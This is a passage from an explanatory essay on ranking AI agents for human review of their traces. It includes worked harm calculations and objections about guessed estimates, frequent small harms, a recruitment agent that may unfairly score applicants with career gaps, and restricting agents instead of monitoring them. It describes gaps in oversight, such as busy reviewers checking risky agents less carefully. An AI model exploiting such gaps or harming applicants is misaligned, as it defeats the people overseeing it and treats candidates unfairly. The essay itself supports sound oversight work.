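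People also don't follow the guidance consistently. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted their oversight to the task's risk and importance, but also to their trust in the agent and the time they had. A busy reviewer might therefore check a dangerous agent less carefully than a harmless one.

A company could test its ranking by scoring last year's agents using only what it knew at the time, then checking whether the high-ranked agents caused most of the harm. The test would be biased if it counted only problems found by reviewers, because reviewers would have spent most of their time on high-ranked agents. It would be better to count problems found through random samples and outside complaints.

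### Objections to ranking

One objection is that the harm estimates are guesses. Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, propose a similar list of criteria for choosing which of an agent's decisions to examine, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assess or combine them. Teams often have to set priorities before they understand the consequences, and the formula can make their guesses look like measurements.

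But a team with limited time has to guess. If it gives every agent equal time, it assumes that an hour of review is equally useful on each. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, which have even less to do with risk. If the team writes down its estimates, colleagues can at least challenge them. The team can also repeat the calculation with high and low values and group agents into broad tiers if their order keeps changing. In the example, it would put the test agent in the top tier until someone had checked the sandbox.

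Another objection is that ranking neglects small, frequent harms. Suppose the summariser runs 50,000 times a month and the coding agent 200 times:

- Summariser: 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 250 points of harm
- Coding agent: 200 × 0.005 × 100 = 100 points of harm

The summariser does more harm in total, yet it ranks last. The formula counts only the harm in the run the reviewer reads, but finding one example of a common fault may let the team prevent thousands more.

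Counting the harm that a repair would prevent corrects this. Reading 100 summaries takes ten hours and should turn up about one fault. If fixing its cause would remove a fifth of the summariser's errors, the team would avoid 50 points of harm a month. With a 10% chance that a reviewer misses a fault, the expected gain is about 4.5 points per hour of reading in the first month alone, over ten times the coding agent's score. The gain from further reading would shrink as the team fixed the most common causes.

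This doesn't fully answer the objection, because some frequent harms can't be seen in any single trace. X0PA, a recruitment-software company in IMDA's case studies, trains its users to watch for agents that misinterpret unusual career paths. One low score for an applicant who took five years off may look reasonable. If the agent gives low scores to most such applicants, the company may be rejecting good candidates unfairly. It would have to compare results across many applicants to find out, because reading more traces from high-ranked agents wouldn't reveal the pattern.

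A more basic objection is that companies should restrict agents instead of spending so much time watching them. Restricting them is often cheaper. If the production coding agent could only propose changes for an engineer to approve, its harm might fall from 100 points to 10 and its score from 0.40 to 0.04. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted. The engineer also needs time to review the proposals and may start approving them without much thought, so the company still has to read some of the traces behind them.
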